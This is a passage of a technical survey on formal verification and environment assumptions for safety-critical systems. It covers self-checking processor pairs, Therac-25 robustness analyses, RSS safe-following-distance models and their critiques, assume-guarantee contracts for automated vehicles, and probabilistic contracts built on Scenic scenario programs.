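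In the model, a distributor copies an input x to both processors, and a working processor computes f(x), where f can be any function. The distributor and the processors may deliver wrong values, but the checker is perfect, for simplicity. Rushby adds an ideal processor that never fails and a module that holds the assumptions made so far. The goal is to prove that whenever the fault flag is not raised, the pair's output equals the ideal processor's.

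At first there are no assumptions, the claim fails, and the model checker returns a counterexample. The engineer works out what went wrong, adds an assumption that excludes it, and runs the check again. The claim holds once the list contains four assumptions:

- If both processors are faulty, their outputs differ.
- If two working processors receive different inputs, their outputs differ.
- If the processors receive different inputs and at least one is faulty, their outputs differ.
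- If both processors receive the same input, it is the correct one.

Rushby had thought of the double processor failure before he started. The other three assumptions concern the distributor, which is easy to overlook because it may be no more than a solder joint. But a bad joint can add resistance and lower the voltage, so one processor reads a 1 where the other reads a 0.

Even when both processors work, a single fault in the distributor can defeat the protection. Suppose f squares its input, the correct input is 3, and the distributor delivers 2 to one processor and −2 to the other. Both compute 4, so the checker detects no disagreement and the pair outputs 4 instead of 9. Rushby removes the flaw by having each processor send the checker its input along with its output. Working processors pass their inputs on correctly, so the checker detects that 2 and −2 differ and raises the flag.

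Two of the other assumptions fail only if two parts are faulty at once, which engineers may consider improbable. The redesign still depends on the remaining assumption, that the distributor never sends the same wrong value to both processors, and Rushby leaves responsibility for it to whoever uses the pair.

The model checker finds the counterexamples, but a person has to generalize from them to assumptions. An engineer who responded to the first distributor fault by assuming that the distributor never fails would have finished sooner and had a valid proof, but the flaw would still have been in the design.

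### Hazard analysis in reverse

Each counterexample describes a hazard to the design, and its negation is an assumption, so Rushby calls assumption discovery the dual of hazard analysis. He uses "hazard" for the whole scenario, whereas STPA uses it for the resulting system state. If H is the set of all environment behaviors that can make the component break G, then W is the set of all other environment behaviors.

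Rushby (2007) points out in *Just-in-Time Certification* that certification requires people to anticipate every circumstance that can arise between a system and its environment, much as formal verification examines every state the two can reach together. He regards fault trees and similar techniques as approximate versions of the same search because they follow only some of the paths.

This convincingly describes searching a model, but hazard analysts also change the model. An analyst studying a diagram of a control structure may notice that a maintenance crew is missing and add it, whereas a model checker cannot extend its own model. The two activities also lead to different work. An assumption about another designed component can become a requirement for its supplier, but the self-checking pair's environment is nature, so engineers can only judge a bad case improbable, change the design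 or accept the risk.

### How far the environment may stray

The weakest assumption also shows how much unexpected behavior a design tolerates. Zhang and colleagues define a system's robustness as the behaviors in W that the expected environment does not produce. Their therapy machine passes verification with an operator who follows the procedure. They then redesign it so that B works only after the beam has finished switching. Their tool lists key sequences that the new design tolerates and the old one does not, including X, Up, E, Enter, B. Such lists can be infinite, so the tool groups sequences by the last normal state and the first deviating action, and reports the shortest in each group.

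In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) describe a deviation as a set of extra transitions in the environment's state machine and compute the largest sets a system tolerates. They compare the Therac-25 with its predecessor, the Therac-20, which had hardware interlocks. Both models are safe if the nurse follows the procedure, so ordinary verification does not distinguish them, but the Therac-20 tolerates strictly more deviation. If the nurse chooses the electron beam, goes back and switches to X-rays, the Therac-25 can fire before its turntable has moved the protective flattener into place. Meira-Góes and colleagues repair the Therac-25 model in software by making it ignore all key presses after the "beam ready" message until the turntable is in position. The repaired model tolerates exactly as much deviation as the Therac-20.

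Both studies link their dangerous sequence to the real overdoses, but the sequences run in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues find the danger in a change from X-rays to electrons, where the beam lags behind the spreader. Meira-Góes and colleagues find it in a change from electrons to X-rays, where the turntable lags behind the beam. Each result is correct for its model, but neither calculation could have shown that the real machine worked differently.

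A more ordinary example is a pump that lets patients dose their own pain medicine. The property is that the pump gives no medicine after a power failure. The nurse is expected never to unplug the pump during treatment, and the analysis makes this unstated assumption explicit by showing that the pump tolerates no deviation in which somebody unplugs it.

Computation time depends heavily on the structure of the model. In the worst case, the Therac-25 model requires examining on the order of 2⁴²⁰ state sets. With a shortcut that skips redundant sets, every case study by Meira-Góes and colleagues finished in under five seconds on a laptop. All of them except a toy example exceeded the five-minute limit without it.

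### Assumptions that a car can check

Engineers can list the few keys a nurse might press at a terminal, but they have no comparable list of what other road users might do. In *Introspective Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2019) considers cases in which engineers do not know how other agents will behave, or even which agents are present. He proposes analyzing what they do know, the vehicle and its sensors, to derive a condition on what the sensors report.

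The problem takes three inputs: a system M, a specification Φ, and a sensor model Σ that contains every sequence of readings the sensors could physically produce. The task is to find an assumption Ψ, stated in terms of the system's own state, its sensor readings and its outputs, such that

M satisfies Ψ ⇒ Φ in every environment consistent with Σ.

Seshia also requires that the vehicle be able to check Ψ with little computational effort while driving, ideally an amount that does not grow with the length of the trip. Ψ must also fail well before Φ does, so that a run-time monitor can trigger a response in time.

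Engineers want the car never to touch anything, including objects it cannot see. Seshia replaces this goal with a specification about the objects the sensors currently detect, over a short time window, and requires that the specification imply the original goal.

In his example, an automated car travels at 20 m/s beside a lane of five slow cars, labeled A to E, any of which might pull out. A laser sensor, treated as perfect, covers the whole scene. The automated car needs 40 meters to stop. C, D and E are farther away than that, so they may do anything. The resulting assumption is that A moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and B at less than 0.5 m/s. The automated car rechecks this assumption with every sensor sample, a few milliseconds apart, and switches to a more cautious mode if the assumption fails.

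The numbers are only illustrative. Seshia allows 2 seconds for the stop, but steady braking from 20 m/s over 40 meters takes 4 seconds, so the neighboring cars have more time to drift across.

The form of the specification matters more. The specification covers whatever the sensors detect, so it would include a car approaching from behind even if no engineer had listed one. This partly solves the problem of the forgotten follower. It does not help with a pedestrian hidden behind car B, because the replacement specification no longer implies the original when something in the scene is invisible.

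Seshia derives this assumption by hand, and also describes an algorithm that can derive one for small finite-state models. The algorithm treats driving as a game in which the environment tries to force a violation, and builds a graph of all the ways it can do so. The assumption then forbids enough moves to cut every path from the start to a violation. To give a human driver time to take over, the algorithm uses only cuts at least T steps before the violation, and picks the one with the lowest total weight.

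He tests it on a road divided into ten squares, where one car must keep another in view and a third can block the line of sight. With T = 1, the algorithm returns three moves that the other cars must not make. Seshia acknowledges that the method is hard to scale, needs a road that engineers can sensibly divide into squares, and uses a highly simplified sensor model.

### Contracts about behavior over time

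The game uses Generalized Reactivity (1), or GR(1), specifications. If the environment starts correctly, always obeys certain rules and keeps returning to certain conditions, the system must meet requirements of the same three kinds. Narter and colleagues use this format in their emergency-braking study, where the tool derived the condition that the obstacle must be at least 20 meters away whenever no warning is active. They describe this as the weakest condition under which every command the supervisor may issue without a warning is acceptable to the vehicle.

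To obtain a condition on the distance alone, the tool has to eliminate the command, an internal variable that should not appear in the combined contract. Over unlimited time, GR(1) may be unable to express the exact condition, for instance if it requires something to eventually hold forever. In that case, the tool returns a GR(1) condition that is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary.

Narter and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing the tool with an exhaustive check on thousands of small random problems. They found no unsound result in 16,000 comparisons. On nontrivial problems, the procedure that generates requirements on the environment gave the exact answer only 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 78.6 percent for the procedure that generates guarantees. An overly strict assumption is safe, but a car that relied on one would slow down or hand over control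 in situations it could have handled.

Running time depends mainly on how many variables the tool must eliminate. In one family of problems with true-or-false variables, eliminating two took 0.06 seconds, six took 27 seconds, and eight took more than ten minutes. In comparable problems with real numbers, eliminating up to eight took less than 0.8 seconds. An exact method based on automata was faster when there were many variables to eliminate, taking 7.8 seconds for seven where the new tool took 137. But it needed over five minutes for six recurring requirements, while the new tool handled eight in under half a second. The braking study eliminated five variables.

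### What a derived assumption cannot mention

A derived assumption can refer only to the variables and events in the model. If the model represents two real situations identically, the assumption allows both or excludes both. For example, a model of only the ego vehicle and an obstacle ahead cannot yield a condition on the car behind. Adding that car's position to the model is not enough if the guarantee still concerns only what lies ahead, because the weakest assumption then allows the car behind to do anything.

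A model of the self-checking pair can include every part and still leave out an event. Ordinary finite-state model checkers cannot leave f undefined, so engineers usually substitute a simple function, such as x + 1. Two working processors that receive 2 and −2 then output 3 and −1, and the checker raises the flag. Since x + 1 never gives the same result for two different inputs, the event "different inputs, equal outputs" cannot occur in this model. The search finishes without producing an assumption about that event, and the design flaw remains.

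Rushby's undefined function avoids this by leaving open what the designers have not settled. This can produce false alarms, because the flaw is harmless if the real f never repeats a value. The search can also find assumptions only about the parts that the modeller left open. Rushby models the checker as perfect, so the search cannot return an assumption about a checker that lets unequal results through. Meira-Góes and colleagues likewise add transitions only between existing environment states, using existing actions, and leave new states to future work.

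Even so, derived assumptions could have helped with accidents like the Mars Polar Lander's. If engineers had modeled the leg sensors as an input that may signal touchdown at any time, the calculation would have returned the condition "no touchdown signal before the lander is on the ground", even if none of the modelers knew about the noise from the unfolding legs. People who did know about it could then have pointed out that the condition was false.

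The rental cars are a harder case. A model of the anti-theft device could have yielded the assumption that only a thief moves a car with its engine off, but it would not have included a ferry. Whether some hazards escape every such model is a matter of philosophical dispute. Still, a rental company could answer "when else does a car move with its engine off?" much more easily than "what could go wrong?"

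## What the proof assumes about other agents

Even when an environment model includes every road user near the ego vehicle, engineers must decide how badly each may behave. The main options are to let other agents do anything physically possible, hold them to stated bounds, assume they cooperate, or give their behavior probabilities learned from data. If a model allows more behavior, a proof covers more, and real traffic is more likely to stay within the model. But the controller then has fewer actions that are safe in every case.

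### Agents that may do anything

An adversarial model allows every motion that physics permits. Engineers apply it using reachable sets. A car's reachable set contains every state the car could be in at a given time. If a car can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction, then after one second it can be anywhere within 4 meters of the point it would have reached at constant velocity, and after two seconds anywhere within 16 meters. A controller that keeps its vehicle out of this area avoids the car, whatever the other driver does.

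*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses reachable sets to check maneuvers that a language model proposes. For each maneuver, it calculates which states the ego vehicle could reach at each time step, and removes those in which the vehicle would overlap with another road user or break the specification. If no states remain at some step, the maneuver has no safe version. In one test, a car instructed to drive faster approached a German junction at 7.7 m/s. The language model first proposed accelerating into the right lane. The set for that maneuver was empty after 2.4 seconds, because every remaining state overlapped with the predicted position of the car ahead. Slowing down in the same lane passed the check, even when *SanDRA* used sets of possible positions for the other vehicles instead of their most likely paths.

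Exact reachable sets are generally infeasible to compute, so Lin and colleagues use slightly larger ones for the ego vehicle. Enlarging the set is cautious for other vehicles but optimistic for the ego vehicle. An empty set still proves that no safe action exists, but a non-empty one may contain no path that the real car can drive. The guarantee therefore depends on a fail-safe plan, such as braking to a standstill, which the system calculates in parallel.

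The difficulty with adversarial models is that the set of positions other agents could reach grows quickly. A lane is about 3.5 meters wide, so a car alongside could be in the ego vehicle's lane within a second. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider a car surrounded by others, which cannot ensure that none of them hits it. This situation arises on any highway with more than two lanes, and they write that forbidding it "amounts to staying in the parking lot", although even parking would not guarantee safety, since other drivers can hit a parked car.

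When engineers use such a model for verification, the same problem appears as false alarms. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, note that verifiers of hardware and device drivers routinely use models that allow more behavior than the real environment can produce. They expect this approach to generate so many spurious bug reports in rush-hour traffic that verification becomes useless. A report might show three drivers converging on the ego vehicle, which the model allows but real traffic would not produce. Engineers then have to separate such cases from real faults.

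Working systems therefore limit what they assume other agents might do. Lin and colleagues claim freedom from collisions only for behavior that fits their assumed traffic rules and other modeling assumptions. In their highway simulation, they looked only 1.6 seconds ahead with set-based predictions, compared with 3 seconds when they predicted only the most likely paths.

### Bounds and the safe following distance

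Human drivers do not plan for the extreme worst case either. The law of negligence requires them to take reasonable care, which includes making reasonable assumptions about what others might do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who work at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, turned one interpretation of this duty into a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its best-known part is a formula for how far one car must stay behind another:

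d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2c.

Here v is the follower's speed and u is the leader's. The response time ρ is how long the follower takes to start braking, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. After that, the follower brakes at b or harder. The leader never brakes harder than c. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers while responding. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the leader's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

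For two cars at 20 m/s, with a response time of 1.5 seconds, no acceleration, b = 6 m/s² and c = 8 m/s²,

d = 30 + 33.3 − 25 = 38.3 m.

If the follower may accelerate at 2 m/s² while responding, it covers 32.25 meters in that time and starts braking at 23 m/s, so

d = 32.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 51.3 m.

Caution about other drivers reduces how much traffic a road can carry. The following figures assume that every car is 5 meters long, travels at 20 m/s, and keeps exactly the safe distance.

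| Assumption | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes at up to 6 m/s² | 30.0 m | 2,060 |
| Leader brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 38.3 m | 1,660 |
| The same, and follower may accelerate at 2 m/s² while responding | 51.3 m | 1,280 |
| Leader may stop instantly, follower does not accelerate | 63.3 m | 1,050 |

In the last row, c is infinite, so the follower has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would not allow a normal flow of traffic. A lower c permits smaller gaps, but a real driver is more likely to exceed it, so the researchers want regulators to set the values.

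RSS also specifies what the follower must do when the distance becomes too small, for instance because the leader slows down. The follower may accelerate at up to a during the response time, then must brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction over time. Two cars must be too close before they can collide, and the formula ensures that a follower who responds correctly as soon as the gap becomes too small will get through the dangerous period without hitting the leader. As a contract, this assumes that the leader stays within the limit c, and the follower guarantees never to hit the leader.

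### Criticisms of RSS

The main published criticism concerns physics. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the formula needs correct measurements, that driving conditions vary widely, and that surroundings can make a situation unsafe even when every vehicle has followed the rules. Suppose the follower in the example stays 38.3 meters behind the leader and drives onto a patch of ice, where it can brake at only 3 m/s², just as the leader reaches dry road and brakes at 8 m/s². The follower would now need 71.7 meters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for wet or icy roads, but this only helps if the car has information about the ice before reaching it.

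The 2019 critique also proposes a new distance equation for edge cases outside the original analysis. One limit of the original is that its proof assumes the following vehicle brakes less sharply than the lead vehicle (b < c). Suppose an automated car with good brakes (b = 8 m/s²) follows a heavy truck (c = 4 m/s²), both at 20 m/s. With a response time of 1.5 seconds and no acceleration, the formula gives a safe distance of 5 meters. But the gap shrinks by 9 meters before their speeds match at 8 m/s, so the car hits the truck while both are moving, even though the car's stopping point would be behind the truck's.

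*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends the use of parameters on the grounds that human drivers constantly make assumptions about each other. It argues that the values in RSS represent a "reasonable and foreseeable" worst case, which each society can adjust to its own balance of safety and usefulness. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the numbers are arbitrary, but it does not address sensor errors or unexpected ice.

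Another objection is that the RSS rules were not stated in formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates them in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and deliberately leaves out the equations of motion. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) keeps the equations and uses a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. It provides a machine-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions in the direction of travel. The proof covers following distance but not sideways movement. The paper also provides a method for turning the verified model into code to which the proof still applies.

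### Foreseeable behavior and actual behavior

The IEEE 2846-2022 standard covers the assumptions about other road users used in safety models for automated driving, and centers on "reasonably foreseeable" behavior. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) applies the standard to four traffic scenarios. It expresses each assumption as a kinematic bound, a limit on how a road user moves, and uses recorded traffic to set the bounds' values so that the behavior occurs at a credible and measurable rate.

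This makes the assumption checkable, but some real behavior will fall outside the bound. For example, if a braking limit covers 99.9 percent of hard stops, a fleet that encounters a thousand hard stops a day will meet about one driver a day who brakes harder than the limit. The proof does not apply to that encounter, although many such encounters will still end without a collision because the gap is larger than the minimum.

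Measurements of human driving mostly concern following distance, not how hard people brake. Any claim that nobody will collide depends on whether the drivers behind the ego vehicle keep their distance, although the ego vehicle's proof about the car ahead does not. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analyzed 14.3 million data points from Waymo's public motion dataset and found that just over half of drivers kept strictly to a safety-distance rule. Most of the others deviated only slightly. The dataset contains perception errors, so some of the violations may not be real.

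More recent data show the same pattern. *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development* (2025) draws on 34 million miles of driving by more than 3,400 Americans. On roads with a limit of 65 miles per hour, younger drivers followed less than 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead more often than older drivers did. At that speed, RSS with the parameters of the 38.3-meter example requires a gap of about 61 meters, or 2.1 seconds, so drivers of any age who followed within 1.5 seconds were closer than RSS allows.

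For *SinD 2.0*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) filmed six junctions in four Chinese cities from drones. They measured how much time turning drivers left before an oncoming vehicle reached the point where their paths crossed. The median was 3.6 seconds at a junction in Changchun and 7.55 seconds at one in Chongqing, though the Chongqing sample was small. They conclude that the gaps drivers accept depend on layout, visibility and available space, and are not universal. A bound derived from one junction may therefore not hold at another.

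Even good driving can violate formal rules. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) scored driving against 25 rules and found that some flagged replayed expert driving at high rates. According to the paper, these scores should not be read as absolute safety rates, because they mix how often a rule applies with how often drivers break it. Lin and colleagues left traffic rules out of one of their evaluations because many human drivers in the data had violated them. None of these studies measures how often drivers exceed the braking limit c, the number the ego vehicle's proof depends on.

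### Agents that cooperate

Bounds on another driver's acceleration leave out the driver's goals, and most drivers want to avoid a crash. In *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019) include these goals by writing the contract's assumptions and guarantees in terms of priorities. Each agent ranks properties such as safety, lawfulness and comfort, and guarantees to choose the action that does best by its ranking. Each agent also assumes that every other agent has a ranking with safety at the top.

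They derive a few rules for agents on the road from this. An agent takes no action that makes a collision inevitable, and it follows traffic law unless doing so would make one inevitable. It may break the law to get out of a deadlock if it can do so safely. It assumes that other agents also won't make a collision inevitable, and that they will often, but not always, obey the law. A group of agents is compatible if each agent's guarantee is among the assumptions of all the others.

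One example from Phan-Minh and colleagues is a game between two automated cars. Car Y finds debris on its side of the road and can either wait or break the law by passing on the other side. Car X approaches from the opposite direction and can either keep its speed or accelerate. They score each outcome for each car by which of the car's three ranked properties it satisfies, with each property outweighing all lower-ranked ones combined. In each cell, the first number is X's score and the second is Y's.

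| | Y waits | Y passes |
|---|---|---|
| X keeps its speed | 6, 3 | 6, 6 |
| X accelerates | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither car could do better by changing only its own action. Either X keeps its speed and Y passes, or X accelerates and Y waits. If X aims for the second and Y for the first, X accelerates, Y passes, and both score zero. The cars cannot work out which outcome to choose from each other's priorities alone, so they need to communicate or follow a convention. They could also both be cautious, with X keeping its speed and Y waiting. Each is then safe whatever the other does, but Y stays stuck behind the debris longer than necessary.

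Phan-Minh and colleagues call an action blameworthy if it violates the agent's own guarantee, thereby breaks another agent's assumption, and results in an unwanted situation. This definition works well when one car runs a red light, but it is harder to apply when X accelerates and Y passes, because neither action would have caused a crash if the other car had chosen differently. Arguably, neither car made the collision inevitable. If so, both kept their guarantees and the hazard is emergent.

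Cooperation also depends on shared information. In a second game, two cars approach a yellow light. One wrongly believes the light is about to turn red, expects the other to believe this too, and slows down. The other correctly expects the light to stay yellow long enough for both to get through, assumes the first car knows this, and drives on. They collide, although each chose the best action given what it believed.

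The theorems in the paper establish when a ranking of properties gives one unambiguous ordering of the available actions. They do not show that cars with such rankings never collide. They also rely on an "oracle" that predicts which properties each action will satisfy. But the approach lets cars use gaps they would have to pass up under a more defensive model, and engineers could plausibly get automated cars to follow the necessary conventions. Human drivers have no published ranking, and Phan-Minh and colleagues leave them to future work.

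### Fulfilling a contract by breaking its assumption

All of these contracts have a loophole if the ego vehicle can influence whether the assumption A holds. In saturated form, a contract requires only that the guarantee G holds or A does not, so a controller can satisfy it by making A false.

Suppose the assumption A is "if the ego vehicle ever changes lanes, the driver in the next lane has left a gap from the start", and the guarantee G is "no collision". If the neighboring driver has left no gap, A is true as long as the ego vehicle stays in its lane. Changing lanes causes a collision, but it also makes A false, so the collision does not violate the contract. A human designer would probably notice the problem, but a synthesis program, which constructs a controller automatically from a specification, accepts any controller that satisfies the formula.

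In *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues give a test that excludes such assumptions. They treat the environment as following a strategy, a rule that determines its next move only from what has happened so far. An assumption is proper if at least one behavior satisfies it and every behavior that satisfies it can come from a strategy that keeps the assumption true whatever the controller does. If the environment follows such a strategy, A stays true, so the controller can fulfill "A implies G" only by delivering G.

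The lane-change assumption fails this test. It holds when the neighbor leaves no gap and the ego vehicle stays in its lane, but a neighbor who leaves no gap cannot ensure that it holds, because the ego vehicle might still change lanes. For such cases, Aminof and colleagues calculate the largest part of the assumption that is proper, which they call its core. Here the core is "the driver in the next lane always leaves a gap", a much stronger assumption that is false in ordinary traffic.

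An assumption that mentions only what the environment controls is always proper, provided that some behavior satisfies it. For example, "the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s²" is proper because the ego vehicle does not control the other car's brakes. But "the car behind always stays at least 10 meters away" is not proper if the ego vehicle can violate it by braking hard. Engineers can replace it with an assumption about how quickly and how hard the follower brakes, which the follower can satisfy whatever happens in front of it.

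Two proper assumptions can combine into an improper one, so engineers who compose contracts from several suppliers have to repeat the test on the combined assumption. Take "the ego vehicle signals or the other car brakes" and "the ego vehicle signals or the other car does not brake". The other car can satisfy either one alone by reacting to the signal. Together, they are equivalent to "the ego vehicle signals", which the ego vehicle can make false by not signaling. The test can require a lot of computation, because it translates the assumption into a state machine whose size may grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

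### Agents with a learned probability model

A learned model gives each behavior a probability, so the controller no longer has to prepare equally for a gentle slowdown and an emergency stop. A proof can then show that, if the model is correct, the chance of a collision stays below some value. The controller can keep smaller gaps and make fewer needless stops than it could with a worst-case model.

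Seshia and colleagues discuss inferring people's goals from their behavior. The accuracy of the inference depends on which features of the situation the designers include and on the amount and quality of the data, so they want the model to represent its own uncertainty. If a driver is estimated to yield between 90 and 97 percent of the time, for example, the proof should hold for every value in that range. *SafeCast* (2025), a traffic forecasting system, combines learning with bounds by inferring the RSS limits on acceleration and braking from road users' past movements. This makes its forecasts less conservative, but drivers may be able to brake harder than they have in the recorded data.

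Rare behavior is the biggest problem for learned models. If drivers do something on average once in a million hours, there is about a 37 percent chance that a million hours of recordings will not include it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a related calculation to argue against proving safety by mileage. Showing that a car causes fewer than one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and testers would have to start again whenever the software changed.

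Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also show why a model of other drivers can be accurate for one controller and wrong for another. Suppose a simulator perfectly predicts the accident rate of a car's current software. Engineers then install new software that very occasionally does something odd, which confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The simulator may not include this reaction, because the old software never provoked it. They make this argument about simulators, but it applies equally to any model learned from people's behavior around an earlier version of the car.

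### Not to blame and no collision

Guaranteeing that the ego vehicle will not collide is different from guaranteeing that it will not be to blame for a collision. A proof that treats other agents as adversaries guarantees that it will not collide, within the physical limits of the model, but such a proof is seldom available on a shared road. A proof that uses a learned model of other agents provides neither guarantee, only a probability of collision. Profiles identify who is to blame when an agent breaks its guarantee. They can also prevent collisions among compatible agents if those agents also agree on the facts and on which outcome to aim for.

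Under RSS, if the ego vehicle responds properly and the car ahead respects the limit c, the ego vehicle will not hit it. If all cars on a multi-lane road respond properly to each other, none of them will collide. But if only the ego vehicle follows the rules, it can still be in a crash, though not one it caused. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) says it is unrealistic to expect every driver to follow RSS exactly, and uses the model to assign responsibility after simulated crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) likewise predicts significant numbers of unavoidable collisions due to human error as long as automated cars share the road with people.

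In the earlier example of a car that brakes for an obstacle and is hit from behind, the follower is responsible under RSS. It was 20 meters behind, well short of the required 38.3. The ego vehicle's only duty to the follower was not to brake harder than c.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered what would happen if RSS also required a car to speed up slightly when someone approaches fast from behind. The car could then have to accelerate because of the vehicle behind and brake because of the vehicle ahead. To resolve this conflict, the controller would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes more computation and needs a different kind of proof. Without this duty, the controller can calculate an acceleration limit for each other car separately and obey the strictest. Leveson and Thomas say that one condition for analyzing parts separately is that their interactions can be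 studied in pairs. RSS meets this condition partly by excluding a duty that would link three cars. A fast approach from behind is still a hazard under STPA, which counts an injury as a loss regardless of who caused it.

RSS partly compensates for this with another rule. If another car fails to respond properly, the ego vehicle must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. In Mobileye's example, an object suddenly appears in the car's path, and the car must veer into the next lane if that lane is clear, even if this breaks rules about lane markings. The duty applies only if a suitable maneuver exists, and RSS does not guarantee that one will. To find one, the ego vehicle predicts that the other car will keep its current acceleration, or stay stopped once that acceleration has brought it to a stop. A driver who notices the danger late and swerves the same way as the ego vehicle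 can therefore still hit it.

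## Scenario programs as explicit probabilistic environment models

A scenario program defines a probability distribution over scenes and over what the agents in them do, and engineers sample from it to generate simulations. It therefore describes how likely each behavior is, whereas a bound on other drivers' reactions only separates the behavior a proof covers from the behavior it leaves out. Much recent work uses Scenic, a language introduced by Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019). They treat a program as an environment model that specifies the environments in which a system should work correctly with high probability. The first version of Scenic described single moments, and Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) added behavior over time.

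### Objects, requirements and behaviors

Scenic programs consist mainly of objects, which belong to classes with default values. By default, a car stands at a random point on the road and faces the direction of traffic. Engineers override the defaults with specifiers such as "left of" or "facing". They can describe a badly parked car in four lines by picking a random visible point on the curb, putting a car half a meter to the left of that point, and turning the car 10 to 20 degrees away from the direction of the road. The half meter is measured to the car's edge, so the position of its center depends on its width, which depends on the car model. Scenic works out the order in which to calculate these values.

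In Scenic, engineers can give a distribution wherever they could give a number. They can also add hard requirements, which must hold in every scene, and soft requirements, which must hold with at least a stated probability. Scenic achieves that probability by enforcing the soft requirement in the same fraction of scenes.

By default, objects must not overlap, must stay within the mapped area, and must be visible from the ego vehicle. The visibility requirement makes sense for generating camera images, but it can remove a hazard. The default viewing distance is 50 meters, so a motorcycle that starts 80 meters behind the ego vehicle never appears unless the engineer turns off the requirement for that object.

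Agents also have behaviors, which determine actions such as braking or steering at each time step. A behavior can react to the current state of the simulation, and engineers can interrupt it. For example, a car might follow its lane, brake fully whenever anything comes within 5 meters, and then resume following the lane. A separate simulator calculates how the vehicles move.

### What a program means

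One run of a program produces an initial scene and a policy, a rule that chooses the agents' next actions from everything that has happened so far. The meaning of the program is a distribution over these pairs, conditioned on its requirements. If R is the set of runs that satisfy every hard requirement, each run s in R has probability

P(s | R) = P(s) / P(R),

and every other run has probability zero. For example, if x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the program requires x > 0.5, then x is uniform between 0.5 and 1.

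Scenic uses rejection sampling to draw from this distribution. It runs the program and, if the result violates a requirement, discards it and tries again. Fremont and colleagues report that all the reasonable scenarios they tried needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds. If no scene can satisfy the requirements, sampling never ends.

To reduce the number of attempts, Scenic first removes starting positions that could never lead to a valid scene. A car two meters wide cannot have its center within one meter of the road's edge. If two cars must be within 30 meters of each other and face nearly opposite directions, Scenic can ignore stretches of road with no suitable opposing lane within that distance. A car that must enter a junction within 10 seconds at no more than 15 m/s has to start within 150 meters of it. This pruning cut the number of samples needed by a factor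 of three or more in some cases. Pruning does not change the distribution of generated scenes, because rejection would have removed the same scenes.

### The two-car case as a program

The two cars and the obstacle from the earlier braking example fit into a few lines of plain pseudocode:

```
road:      straight and dry
ego:       car at 20 m/s
obstacle:  stationary, 30 m ahead of ego
follower:  car at 20 m/s, 20 m behind ego
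reaction:  random, uniform from 0.5 to 2.5 s

ego behavior:       brake evenly and stop at the obstacle
follower behavior:  continue for the reaction time,
                    then brake at 6 m/s²

end when both cars have stopped or they touch
check that they never touch
```

The follower has 50 meters to stop. With a reaction time of r seconds it needs 20r + 33.3 meters, so it hits the ego vehicle if r is more than about 0.83. On average, 5 of 6 samples therefore end in a collision. If the reaction time is instead uniform from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, 2 of 3 samples end in a collision.

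Both programs describe the same road and cars, and the controller is the same. A worst-case model would give the same result for both ranges, because each includes drivers who react too slowly. The probabilistic result depends on how common those drivers are. An engineer could also get the second result by adding the requirement "reaction at most 1.5 s" to the first program, which discards half the samples, so a requirement that looks like a detail of the scene can remove many of the collisions.

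### Contracts that hold with a probability

The simplest probabilistic contract replaces the assumption with the program. It promises that

P(G) ≥ p

when scenes come from the program. In the two-car case with the wider range of reaction times, "no collision" holds with probability 1/6.

*ScenicProver* keeps the assumption A as well and bounds the probability that a simulated run satisfies "A implies G". This brings back a weakness of ordinary contracts, because a run that breaks A satisfies the contract automatically. Suppose A is "the follower reacts within 1.5 seconds" and reaction times again range from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. Half of the runs break A, and another sixth satisfy A and avoid a collision. The contract therefore holds with probability 2/3, although only a third of the runs that satisfy A avoid a collision. The contract's probability means little unless engineers also report how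 often A holds.

*ScenicProver* accepts three kinds of evidence for the probability p that a contract holds. Engineers can prove the contract, which gives p = 1, or assume a value, for instance from a manufacturer's specification. They can also run a fixed number of simulations and calculate a lower bound on p with a stated confidence. If 300 simulations produce no violation, the standard formula gives a lower bound of 99 percent with 95 percent confidence. A bound of 99.9 percent at the same confidence takes about 3,000 simulations without a violation.

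When two components have contracts that hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, their composition holds with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

For 0.99 and 0.98 this gives 0.97, and the two confidence levels multiply. The bound requires independent tests but not independent failures, so it holds even if heavy rain disables both components at once. This avoids one problem that Leveson and Thomas see in combining failure rates. However, the bound weakens quickly as components are added. Ten components at 99 percent each guarantee only 90 percent together.

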